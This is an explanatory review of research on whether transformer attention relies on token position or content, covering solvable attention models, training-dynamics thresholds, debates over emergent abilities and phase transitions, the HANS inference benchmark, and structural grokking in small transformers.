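The threshold rises with ω. A larger ω leaves less of the content term in the target, so the student needs more sentences to detect it. An attention matrix that is the same for every sentence can at best match the average of the target. Because the loss is squared, the remaining error from variation between sentences is proportional to (1 − ω)². This factor is 0.49 at ω = 0.3 and 0.25 at ω = 0.5, so the largest reduction in loss that content can provide is roughly halved.

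### A baseline that can use only position

A lower training loss does not show that good predictions require content. Cui and colleagues therefore compared the student with a linear layer, f(x) = Wx, where W is a trainable 2×2 matrix. W serves as an attention matrix but is the same for every sentence, so this baseline can use only position.

With four numbers to learn and a very large number of sentences, the baseline reaches its best possible value at any α. That value is the average of the target's attention matrix,

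Ŵ = (1 − ω) · (average content matrix) + ωA

In the detailed case, the content term puts an average weight of about 0.557 on the token itself. The token's combined weight on itself is then 0.7 × 0.557 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.57, and the other weight is 0.43.

The formulas for the test error then make it possible to compare three fixed choices. The error is the mean squared difference from the target per output entry.

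| Attention weights | Test error at ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere, as in a student with Q = 0 | about 0.0044 |
| 0.57 and 0.43, as in the linear baseline | about 0.0020 |
| Those of a student with Q̂ = Q⋆ | about 0.00045 |

A student with the exact content direction would thus have less than a quarter of the baseline's error. Finite data do not give it the exact direction, so its error is lower than the baseline's only above a second threshold, α_l. Below α_c, the student at its lowest training loss relies on position, as the baseline does. It does worse because its weights fluctuate with the tokens, while the baseline can set its weights freely and keep them constant. At α_c, the student's lowest minimum becomes content-based and its test error drops noticeably, but not below the baseline's.

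In every setting that Cui and colleagues tried, α_l was at least as large as α_c. They suggest that the attention layer must adopt the content-based solution before it can beat the best positional one. For this target, that requirement is certain, because no purely positional layer can do better than the average matrix. Between the two thresholds, however, attending by content fits the training data better but still predicts less accurately.

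### Changes to the model

The solvable model differs greatly from a language model because it has one query number per token, shared weights and unrelated tokens. Cui and colleagues changed these features one at a time at ω = 0.3, then mapped the transition again for a range of ω. As before, they compared the training losses that gradient descent reached from a positional start and from a content-based start.

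| Change | Effect on the transition |
|---|---|
| The two tokens share a random component | Seems to move to larger α |
| Separate weights for queries and keys | Moves to larger α |
| Two numbers per query instead of one | Persists, with noisier results |
| A trainable value matrix | Stays at nearly the same place |

Separate query and key weights double the number of unknowns, so it makes sense that they need more sentences. Training the value matrix hardly changed the threshold, even though it had d × d trainable entries, with d reduced to 500.

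The test with correlated tokens made them far less dependent on each other than words in a real sentence are. Each token was the sum of its own random vector, scaled by 0.5, and a vector shared by both tokens, scaled by 0.1. The correlation between corresponding entries is then 0.01/0.26, or about 0.04.

The student with two numbers per query (a "rank-2" student) helps test whether a layer can use position and content together. With a single vector Q, putting weight on one direction affects how the scores respond to the other. With two vectors, one could follow Q⋆ and the other p₁. Cui and colleagues tried starting training this way, and also with both vectors positional or both content-based. The mixed start did about as well as the better of the other two, so it gave no clear sign that combining the mechanisms helps in this task. But heads in real transformers have queries of length 64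 or more, and a clean switch in which m or θ is exactly zero may be partly due to the narrowness of this student.

These four checks are experiments without matching theoretical curves. Cui and colleagues extended their equations to separate query and key weights and to richer sentences, in which each token has a type, such as verb or pronoun, and the types of different tokens depend on each other. They expect that a low-rank value matrix would also be tractable. The extended equations are much longer, and Cui and colleagues did not use them to locate a threshold.

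The model is also simplified in depth. In *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed stacks of several attention layers with tied, low-rank weights. They derived sharp thresholds for the amount of data needed to predict better than chance. They studied how well the best possible learner could do, not whether a positional or a content-based solution has the lowest training loss.

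### What lacks a proof

Cui and colleagues call their main statement a "Result" rather than a theorem. The derivation assumes that the GAMP algorithm converges to a fixed point. They believe this can be proved, but the usual proofs rely on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and the student's loss has at least two separate valleys. A complete proof would also have to show that no other point has a lower loss than the solutions they found.

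*Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for simpler models, which predict a single number from one weighted sum of the inputs. The loss may have several local minima. The paper shows that the lowest loss cannot lie below the value in the physicists' formula and that a message-passing algorithm reaches that value, so the formula is exact. The proof requires the stability condition that a certain product of α and two averages stays below 1, and the simple formula is wrong when this condition fails.

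Cui and colleagues had proposed the same two-sided strategy for their own model and identified the same condition to check. The theorem of Vilucchio and colleagues does not cover the attention layer, whose output depends on one weighted sum for each token. Still, the theorem and the agreement with gradient descent at d = 1,000 both suggest that the missing proof is more a technical gap than a reason to doubt the formulas.

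### What training finds from a random start

A more serious limitation is that the calculation identifies the lowest point of the loss, but a training run need not end there. In the main experiments, gradient descent started at or near the solution it was meant to reach. Starting from Q⋆ requires already knowing the answer to the task, which nobody does when training a real model.

In another appendix, Cui and colleagues started from random weights instead. They set α = 2 and ω = 0.3, where the content-based solution has the lower training loss, and used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Of 140 runs with d = 100, some reached the positional solution, some the content-based one and some neither. For larger d, the runs reached the content-based solution less often than the positional one, and many reached neither.

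These runs used a different optimiser and half as many passes through the data as the main experiments, and Cui and colleagues do not explain where the unsuccessful runs got stuck. Even so, the trend with d complicates a simple reading of the result, because the theory becomes exact as d grows, yet at larger d training was less likely to end in the solution that the theory ranks first. Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* that, for a nearly identical target, training from a random start can settle in the positional minimum although the content-based one is lower, even when every step uses a fresh sentence.

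## Whether the shift happens over data, training time or model size

The threshold α_c separates smaller from larger amounts of training data. Cui and colleagues calculated which solution has the lowest training loss for each amount of data. The calculation does not include training time, and they write that it has limited implications for how learning algorithms behave. Popular accounts instead describe a single network that changes its method as it learns. In the July 2025 press release for the journal version, *From position to meaning*, the network first relies on position, then switches to meaning as training continues.

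Every run in their main experiments took the same number of training steps, so only the number of sentences changed with α. Training on 500 sentences for ten times as many steps would still leave α at 0.5. More training steps mean more training examples only if each step uses new examples.

### Four kinds of growth in the solvable model

Model size also covers two quantities, the embedding dimension and the number of parameters. In the solvable model, increasing the embedding dimension, parameters, examples or training steps has different effects.

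| What grows | What stays fixed | Effect at ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentences, n | d | α rises, which favours content |
| Training steps | n and d | α and both minima stay the same |
| Embedding dimension, d | n | α falls, which favours position |
| Parameters, through separate query and key weights | n and d | The threshold rises, which favours position |
| Parameters, through a trainable value matrix | n and d | The threshold hardly moves |

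With 2,000 sentences, α is 2 at d = 1,000, where the content-based solution has the lower loss. At d = 4,000, the same number of sentences gives an α of 0.5. For any fixed number of sentences, a wide enough model falls below the threshold. The student's only trainable weights are the d entries of Q, so widening it also adds parameters.

The result therefore does not support the claim that larger models rely less on position, and taken literally it suggests that they rely on it more. A larger model can still come to rely on content if its developers also give it more training data, but then the data cause the shift. The result also does not show that large language models rely more on position, because each dimension added to the solvable model brings another random number to estimate, and this need not be true of language.

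### Which solution training reaches

Arnaboldi and colleagues worked out where training ends up in a close variant of the solvable model. The student again takes two tokens and has a single weight vector, but the vector's length is fixed and the student outputs the attention matrix itself instead of the mixed tokens. The target mixes a content-based matrix with a positional one, and ω is the positional matrix's share. In the main example, the positional matrix gives each token a weight of 0.88 on itself and 0.12 on the other. Each training step uses a new random sentence, so the number of steps equals the number of training examples.

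At random initialization, the overlaps with the content direction and the positional vector are both close to zero, typically around 0.03 at d = 1,000. The loss has no slope where both overlaps are exactly zero, but it curves downwards in at least one direction. Near this point, each overlap grows roughly in proportion to its current size, at a rate that depends on the curvature in its direction.

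A small difference in growth rates can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose both overlaps start at 0.03 and the positional one grows twice as fast. When it has grown 16-fold, to 0.48, the content overlap has grown only fourfold, to 0.12. The run then moves quickly into the positional minimum. Leaving the starting region takes on the order of d log d steps, which is most of the training time. The curvature in this region determines which direction the run takes, and the direction that is steepest at the start may not lead to the lowest point.

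At ω = 0.67, for example, the content-based minimum is lower, but the steepest direction at the start of training is positional. Most of the runs that Arnaboldi and colleagues plotted ended in the positional minimum. Their theory predicts that training ends there, rather than in the content-based minimum, once ω exceeds about 0.64. In 64 runs at d = 1,000, the share that reached the content-based minimum fell at about the predicted point. So between 0.64 and at least 0.67, a typical run stays positional no matter how many new sentences it receives. When the target is even more strongly positional, the positional minimum is also the lower one, even with unlimited data.

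For one range of settings, a single training run moves from position to content. The loss then has only a content-based minimum, but the steepest direction at the start is positional. The run first approaches the positional solution, slows down where the loss is nearly flat, and then moves towards the content-based one. This is the theory's closest match to the account in the press release, but Arnaboldi and colleagues found it in only one of the six regions into which they divide the possible targets.

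Position vectors can also speed up the start of training. For one target, they reduce the number of steps a student needs to leave the starting region from on the order of d³ to on the order of d log² d. At d = 1,000, that is a reduction from a billion steps to about 48,000, ignoring constant factors. However, the position vectors also create new local minima in which training can end.

The sharp switch between minima depends on how the target combines position and content. In the targets described so far, the positional matrix is added after the softmax, and a student with one softmax cannot reproduce the sum. In an appendix, Arnaboldi and colleagues instead put position inside the softmax of the target, whose weight vector is then

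w⋆ = √(1 − ω²) · (content direction) + ω · (positional direction)

At ω = 0.6, for instance, the target has 0.8 parts content and 0.6 parts position. A student with the same position vectors can copy this mixture exactly, so it doesn't have to rely on only one mechanism. As ω rises from 0 to 1, the best solution moves smoothly from content to position. Arnaboldi and colleagues leave the details and experiments for later work, and they vary the target here, not the amount of data. Still, ordinary transformers add or apply positional information before the softmax, so the smooth case may be more relevant to them.

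### A data threshold that favours position

More data can also make attention more positional. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a task that calls for positional attention. The model receives a sequence of random tokens and has to output, at each position, the token from the previous position (or the last token, for the first position). An induction head relies on an earlier head that does this kind of copying.

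Lavie and colleagues calculated how probable each attention pattern is after training on P sequences. One term in their formula lowers the probability of patterns that random initial weights are unlikely to produce. The other raises the probability of patterns that predict the training answers, and it grows with P. Because of the symmetry of the task, two numbers are enough to describe the pattern: the strength of even attention to all tokens and the strength of attention to the previous token.

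With ordinary softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from nearly even attention to previous-token attention at about 300 training sequences, and the loss drops abruptly. The number of sequences needed for this jump grows roughly as L ln² L, where L is the sequence length. Networks trained with Adam followed the prediction closely, and all the softmax runs reached the most probable pattern. Training from random starting weights was much less reliable in the solvable model of Cui and colleagues.

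The jump disappears in linear attention, which uses the scores directly instead of passing them through softmax. Uniform attention appears first, at a smaller P, and previous-token attention gradually replaces it as P passes through the low hundreds. The task and the data are the same, so softmax determines whether the copying pattern appears suddenly or gradually.

Uniform attention counts as both positional and content-based under the definitions of Urrutia and colleagues, so the copy model starts without a preference and becomes positional as data accumulate. Neither kind of attention is always easier to learn. The copy model likely differs from the solvable model because its positional rule is harder to learn. The student in the solvable model only has to find the strength of one given direction, whereas the copy model must learn which position comes before each of the others.

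### The order of learning in small transformers

In their follow-up study, Urrutia and colleagues tracked both kinds of attention during training. They trained the same kind of transformer (12 layers, one head per layer and rotary encoding) on two tasks that require one to four chained steps, or "hops". Each dataset had 480,000 sequences of 17 tokens, with 90% used for training.

- In the number task, each number gives the distance to the next token to visit, counting backwards, until the chain reaches a letter. In K M R 2 1, the final 1 leads one place back to the 2, which leads two places back to M. The answer is M.
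- In the letter task, the tokens are pairs, and the second letter of a pair names the first letter of the next pair to visit. In C2 A5 DA GD, the final GD leads to DA, which leads to A5. The answer is A5.

The model reached its best accuracy on each task only once its heads were "pure", with one of the two scores high and the other low. These heads appeared in a different order in each task.

On the number task, the model solved one-hop sequences first, then two-, three- and four-hop sequences. Positional heads appeared step by step, because each further hop needs another head that attends a given distance back. The heads that carry a result forward to later layers were content-based and available early, so content-based attention did not have to develop after positional attention. But these heads mostly let a token attend to itself, which is a much simpler use of content than finding a matching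 word.

On the letter task, the model needed only content-based heads. It learned all four chain lengths at nearly the same time, because every chain depended on a last-layer head that formed last. Two tasks with the same structure led to different orders of learning in the same architecture. The experiment doesn't show which mechanism would come first on a task that either could solve, because the number task requires positional attention to find the answer and the letter task requires content-based attention.

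The two mechanisms also differ in how well they extend to longer inputs. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the test sequences by adding tokens before the part that contained the answer, so the model could ignore the added tokens. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to a length of 850, about 50 times the training length. On the number task, the model hardly generalized beyond its training lengths.

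Rotary encoding helps explain the gap. As with the previous-token head in Gemma 7B, a wrong distance can score nearly as high as the right one, and this becomes more likely as the input gets longer. Urrutia and colleagues proved that in a simple construction of a positional head, with vectors of length 1, the best token outscores the runner-up by at most 2π²/n² for n tokens, which is 0.068 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100. Their content-based head can use a very slow rotation, which barely disturbs the match between letters. With 8 letters and a slow rotation speed taken from a trained layer, the corresponding limit is 0.26 for 17 tokens and 0.13 for 100.

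GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar gap when tested without step-by-step reasoning on one-hop versions of the tasks. At 32 tokens, all three scored below 50% on the number task and above 88% on the letter task. At 100 tokens, they scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. These results concern prompt length, so they do not show that training moved the models from one mechanism to the other.

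### From markers to variables

An experiment on artificial computer code comes closer to the idea of a late shift towards meaning. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, trained small transformers on short programs such as "LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1". They distinguished syntactic markers, such as LET, the equals sign and the semicolon, from operands, the variables the model has to look up. A three-layer model first learned to return the value of one variable. The task changed at step 1,500 of 3,500 to adding the values of two variables.

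On both tasks, the last layer at first attended mostly to the markers, and accuracy was low. Accuracy then rose rapidly as attention moved to the operands.

Zhao and Du explain the delay partly through softmax. Training adjusts a token's score in proportion to the attention weight the token already has. If a marker scores 5 points higher than the operand, the operand's weight is at most about e⁻⁵, or 0.007, and its learning signal shrinks accordingly. The model can therefore be slow to learn to use a useful token while it attends strongly to another one. The model learned sooner when Zhao and Du blocked the gradients from the markers or removed the markers from the programs, and later when they added noise to the gradients of the variables.

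All these runs used the same random seed. Zhao and Du chose a smaller model and a lower learning rate for the attention measurements to slow the transition. The task also changed at the start of the addition phase, so that phase does not isolate the effect of longer training on the same data.

A more basic problem for the claim about position and meaning is that the experiment compares attention to two types of token, markers and operands. Every assignment has the same form, so a head could attend to the equals sign because of its content or because of its fixed position in the statement. The attention totals don't distinguish these two cases. The observed shift could therefore be from position to content or from one kind of content to another.

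Zhao and Du also examined checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) of Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. They measured how closely the training gradient for attention matched a pattern that links a variable to its source. The match was near zero early on, rose briefly around step 5,000, fell, and then increased steadily from step 20,000. This is evidence that such links form late in a larger model too, but Zhao and Du again did not compare them with positional attention.

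### How the choice of measure can create a jump

Researchers also disagree about whether such changes are sudden or gradual, a separate dispute that began with model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

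Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, and the answer counts only if all ten are right.

| Probability of getting one token right | Probability of a completely correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

An all-or-nothing score makes steady improvement on single tokens look like a long period of failure followed by sudden success. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues in which the jump disappears when a smooth measure replaces that score.

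Some sudden changes remain even under smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied two such measures to multiple-choice tests, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both began to improve at the same level of pretraining loss as accuracy did. This is evidence of a threshold, although the improvement beyond it may be gradual. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, in a small transformer.

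### Random seeds and averages

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two clusters, one that succeeds and one that fails. As models grow, the share of successful runs can change gradually, even though each model does either well or badly.

Averaging over seeds can hide this split. If successful seeds score 90% and unsuccessful ones 10%, going from two successful seeds in ten to eight raises the average from 26% to 74%. The average changes smoothly, but no model scores near 50%. With one seed per size, the same trend could look like a sudden breakthrough at the first size whose seed succeeded. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found both smooth and abrupt curves depending on the seed, and their conclusions also held for continuous measures of loss.

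In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed individual training runs of Pythia models over time. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one test, the prompt contained a sequence from 1 to 9 and then repeated it up to 8, so the correct next token was 9.

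In the plotted example run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the sharp rise, because probability is a continuous measure. For most of training, though, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous could have taken hundreds of steps. Other seeds learned the task at different times, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

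When the gain occurred, heads that had spread their attention roughly evenly began to attend to the previous token or to the token that the model had to copy. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the gain by inserting the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it. The repetition task needs both the previous-token head, which is positional, and the copying head, which matches content. In this case, the sudden improvement came from learning the two kinds of attention together, and larger models learned the combination sooner.

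### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Physicists use the term "phase transition" more strictly than most participants in this debate. They define it in the limit of infinite size, so finite systems cannot have one, as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes. Lavie and colleagues explain that measured quantities in a finite system normally change smoothly, even if very steeply. They call a rapid change that remains smooth in the infinite limit a crossover.

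By this definition, no trained network has gone through a phase transition, and a steep curve from one model is not enough to tell whether there would be one in the limit. A better test is whether the change becomes steeper as the system grows. In the experiments of Arnaboldi and colleagues, the switch between minima was more gradual at d = 100 than at d = 1,000, as expected if it becomes a step in the limit. The test is less clear for language models. Cui and colleagues point out that these models have no tractable definition of the limit, and researchers could increase their width, depth, number of heads or training data in many combinations.

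Even an exact phase transition can look smooth in one measure and sharp in another. In the solvable model, the lowest training loss has a kink at α_c but no jump, so someone who plotted only that loss could easily miss that the best solution had changed from one mechanism to the other.

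## Word-order rules versus sentence structure

Two tests from grammar research examine a model's answers rather than its attention weights. Both use English sentences for which a simple rule about words or word order gives a different answer from a rule about sentence structure.

### The two tests

In the first test, an inference task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor", although the premise contains every word of that hypothesis.

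A model could get the doctor example wrong by answering "yes" whenever the words overlap, which ignores word order, or by taking the first noun of each sentence as the doer, which relies on word order. Other sentence pairs can distinguish these two shortcuts.

| Premise and hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer from word overlap | Answer from "first noun is the doer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. The actor paid the judge. | yes | yes | no |
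| The doctor was paid by the actor. The doctor paid the actor. | no | yes | yes |
| The doctor paid the actor. The actor paid the doctor. | no | yes | no |

The second test asks a model to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the structural rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They differ for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

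- The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- The structural rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

The model trains only on questions where the rules agree and is tested only on questions where they differ. A model that always follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that always follows the structural rule scores 100%. In a related test, the model must put "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The verb becomes "smile" if it agrees with the nearest noun and "smiles" if it agrees with the subject. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses both tests and a German version of the question test, each with 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples that fit only the structural rule.

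### BERT and the HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built an inference test called HANS around three heuristics:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
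- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The subsequence heuristic is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, and the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. Only the subsequence heuristic relies on linear order alone. The lexical overlap heuristic treats the premise as a bag of words, and the constituent heuristic uses the premise's structure but leads to the wrong conclusion.

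The usual training data favor all three heuristics. In MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not" and keep the heuristic.

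HANS has ten sentence templates for each of three heuristics, and the heuristic gives the right answer for five of them and the wrong answer for the rest. Each template has 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them. The nouns and verbs are interchangeable, so a model can't rule out a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student".

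BERT, a Google transformer that was among the best models of the time, was trained on MNLI and scored 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% where the heuristics give the right answer. Where they give the wrong answer, it scored well below the 50% expected from guessing: 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent.

The results for single templates show that BERT relied on word overlap. It scored 100% on entailed passives, like the judge example, and 0% on passives that are not entailed, like the doctor example. It also scored 0% when the subject and object of an active sentence were swapped. These scores match the word-overlap predictions in every row of the table above and rule out the first-noun heuristic. BERT's best-known failures on HANS therefore come from ignoring word order, not from relying on it too much.

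McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored 100% on all parts of the test. BERT's architecture was therefore not the main obstacle. The structural information was probably available to BERT before the new pairs were added, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for inference.

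HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so their errors do not fit the heuristics.

The random seed also affects how a model generalizes. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes 100 BERT models trained on MNLI with different seeds. Their accuracy on MNLI varied only between 83.6% and 84.8%, but their accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the runs that succeeded on lexical overlap in a separate valley of the loss surface from those that behaved like a bag of words. The solvable attention model also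 has separate minima for its two mechanisms, although neither group of BERT runs corresponds to positional attention.

### HANS scores of newer models

Newly trained BERT models still fail the test. *UNMASK* (2026) reports average accuracies of about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three groups of non-entailed pairs over three new runs. Among the training methods compared that kept accuracy high on entailed pairs, the best raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%.

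Some newer and larger models also do poorly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, scored 52.3% on HANS with a few worked examples in its prompt. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing or from calling every pair an entailment. Multiplying the output of several attention heads by 1.5 raised the score to 54.9%. These heads help the model link a word such as "what" to the place in the sentence where it belongs. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model has some structural information it does not fully use for inference.

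In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on 1,000 MNLI pairs. In one version of the experiment, each training example came with an instruction to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to answer "entailment" merely because the words overlap. The models still got only about 43% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, compared with about 99% of the entailed ones.

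| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Overall HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | Trained on MNLI | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | A few examples in the prompt | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | Trained on 1,000 MNLI pairs with the warning | about 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Trained on 1,000 MNLI pairs with the warning | about 71% |

The models in the table differ in preparation as well as size, so the table cannot isolate the effect of size. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) makes a fairer comparison, using the same prompts for three Mistral models and for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all three trained on the same amount of text. Without worked examples, all the models did poorly on HANS. A single example helped considerably, and the benefit levelled off at around ten examples. Larger models in each family did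 better than smaller ones.

Madaan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on two trillion tokens. It never rose above chance on HANS, while the finished Llama model of the same size did, so the improvement probably comes late in training. But the new model was also at chance on MNLI, where the heuristics usually give the right answer, so its HANS score reflects a general inability to do the task in this format rather than a particular shortcut. The gains from size are also hard to interpret, because a higher overall score could come from a weaker heuristic or a better grasp of the task.

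None of these tests includes the leading models of 2026. They show that word overlap can still cause errors in small models and that larger models do better on average, but they don't show that the problem disappears at any particular size.

### From the linear rule to the structural one

Question formation shows change over time more clearly because researchers can train small transformers from scratch and test them throughout training. Early studies had negative results. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports a strong preference for linear rules and attributes the grammatical successes of large models to their massive training sets.

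*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that such experiments had stopped too early. It trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten random seeds per depth. The models soon answered the ordinary validation questions almost perfectly, which is when earlier researchers had ended training. Between that point and the end of training, the average score of the models with the best depth rose from under 40% to almost 90% on questions that require the structural rule. On the tense test, the average rose from under 50% to almost 80%.

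Murty and colleagues call this delayed change structural grokking. "Grokking" usually means that a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. Here the training data stayed the same, so the shift happened over training time. The average score across seeds rose gradually. For question formation, the researchers scored only the first word of each answer. This shows which auxiliary the model moved, but not whether the rest of the question was correct.

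The switch did not happen in every run. At the best intermediate depths, most of the ten seeds eventually passed 80%, but the shallowest and deepest models rarely or never did. Adding layers therefore helped only up to a point, at least within this amount of training.

All the models, including those that failed, developed internal computations that could be approximated by trees close to the correct grammatical ones. Models of the best depth had the most tree-like computations. As with BERT, a model could have some structure internally and still not use it for the task.

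### How the training data decide

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) traces the outcome to the kind of sentences in the training data. The models in these experiments learn to copy statements as well as form questions. The copied statements need not fit both rules, so they can indirectly favour one of them.

Centre-embedded sentences, which have a clause in the middle, are the decisive test of whether a model uses word-order rules or sentence structure. To predict "does" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model has to connect it with "unicorn" across the clause "who doesn't sing". In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", each auxiliary comes soon after its subject, so neighbouring words are enough to predict it.

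With 50 seeds and 300,000 steps, Qin and colleagues compared three training sets that contained the same questions:

| Statements to copy | Outcome on questions that separate the rules |
|---|---|
| None | No seed learned the structural rule |
| Only statements without centre-embedding | No seed learned the structural rule |
| Only centre-embedded statements | Seeds strongly favoured the structural rule |

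All the models scored 100% on ordinary test questions, so ordinary accuracy gave no sign of which rule a model had learned.

When the training data mixed both kinds of statement, many runs never settled. Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the absolute change in accuracy between consecutive tests. This average is 60 points for a run that alternates between 20% and 80%, and near zero for a settled run. Every settled run in these mixtures ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy, which means it consistently followed one of the two rules. The other runs kept moving between the rules, so a model that has begun to follow the structural rule can stop following it.

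Qin and colleagues conclude that a model switches gradually from the linear to the structural rule only when some of its training data favours each rule. If the data consistently favours one rule, the model learns that rule from the start. The late switch therefore depends on the training set and is not a stage that every transformer goes through. The amount of data does not explain the differences between their mixtures, which all had the same number of examples and varied only in the kind of sentence.

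The training objective matters too. Qin and colleagues cite *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) as finding that transformers learn the structural rule only if they are trained to predict every next word, as language models are.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the question experiment with 80 seeds per setting and 600,000 steps, twice the original training length. When 10% of the statements favoured the structural rule, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%, but individual seeds ended either near 0% or between 80% and 100%. Despite the longer training, some seeds learned the linear rule even when all the statements favoured the structural one.

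When 90% of the statements favoured the structural rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent. Most reached 100%, but a minority ended at 0% because they applied the wrong rule every time.

Large language models may have an advantage here because their training text is far more varied. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites three earlier studies in which pretraining on ordinary text gave models a preference for structural rules.

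These experiments do not show a shift from positional to content-based attention, although they come closest to the popular account in which a network relies first on word order and later on something deeper. To move the first auxiliary, a model has to identify auxiliaries by their content and find the first one by its position. The structural rule also requires both kinds of information. None of these studies measured how much the attention weights depended on position before and after the switch.

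### Answering by sentence pattern

Grammatical structure can itself become a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies models that link a sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of word classes, to a subject domain such as geography, and then answer based on the pattern. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has a similar pattern but makes no sense, and a model still answered "France".

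To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the wording within a pattern, or asked for a fact using a pattern from another domain. The scores below are for the instruction-tuned models.

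| Model size | Original wording | Pattern from another domain | Key words replaced by antonyms | Key words replaced by random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

Larger models did no better when the pattern came from another domain. The largest lost 54 points and the smallest lost 51. On paraphrases within the same domain, however, accuracy rose with model size, from 53% to 84%. The antonym scores suggest that the models made little use of the relationship the sentence stated between two things, but the low scores for random words show that the pattern alone was not enough.

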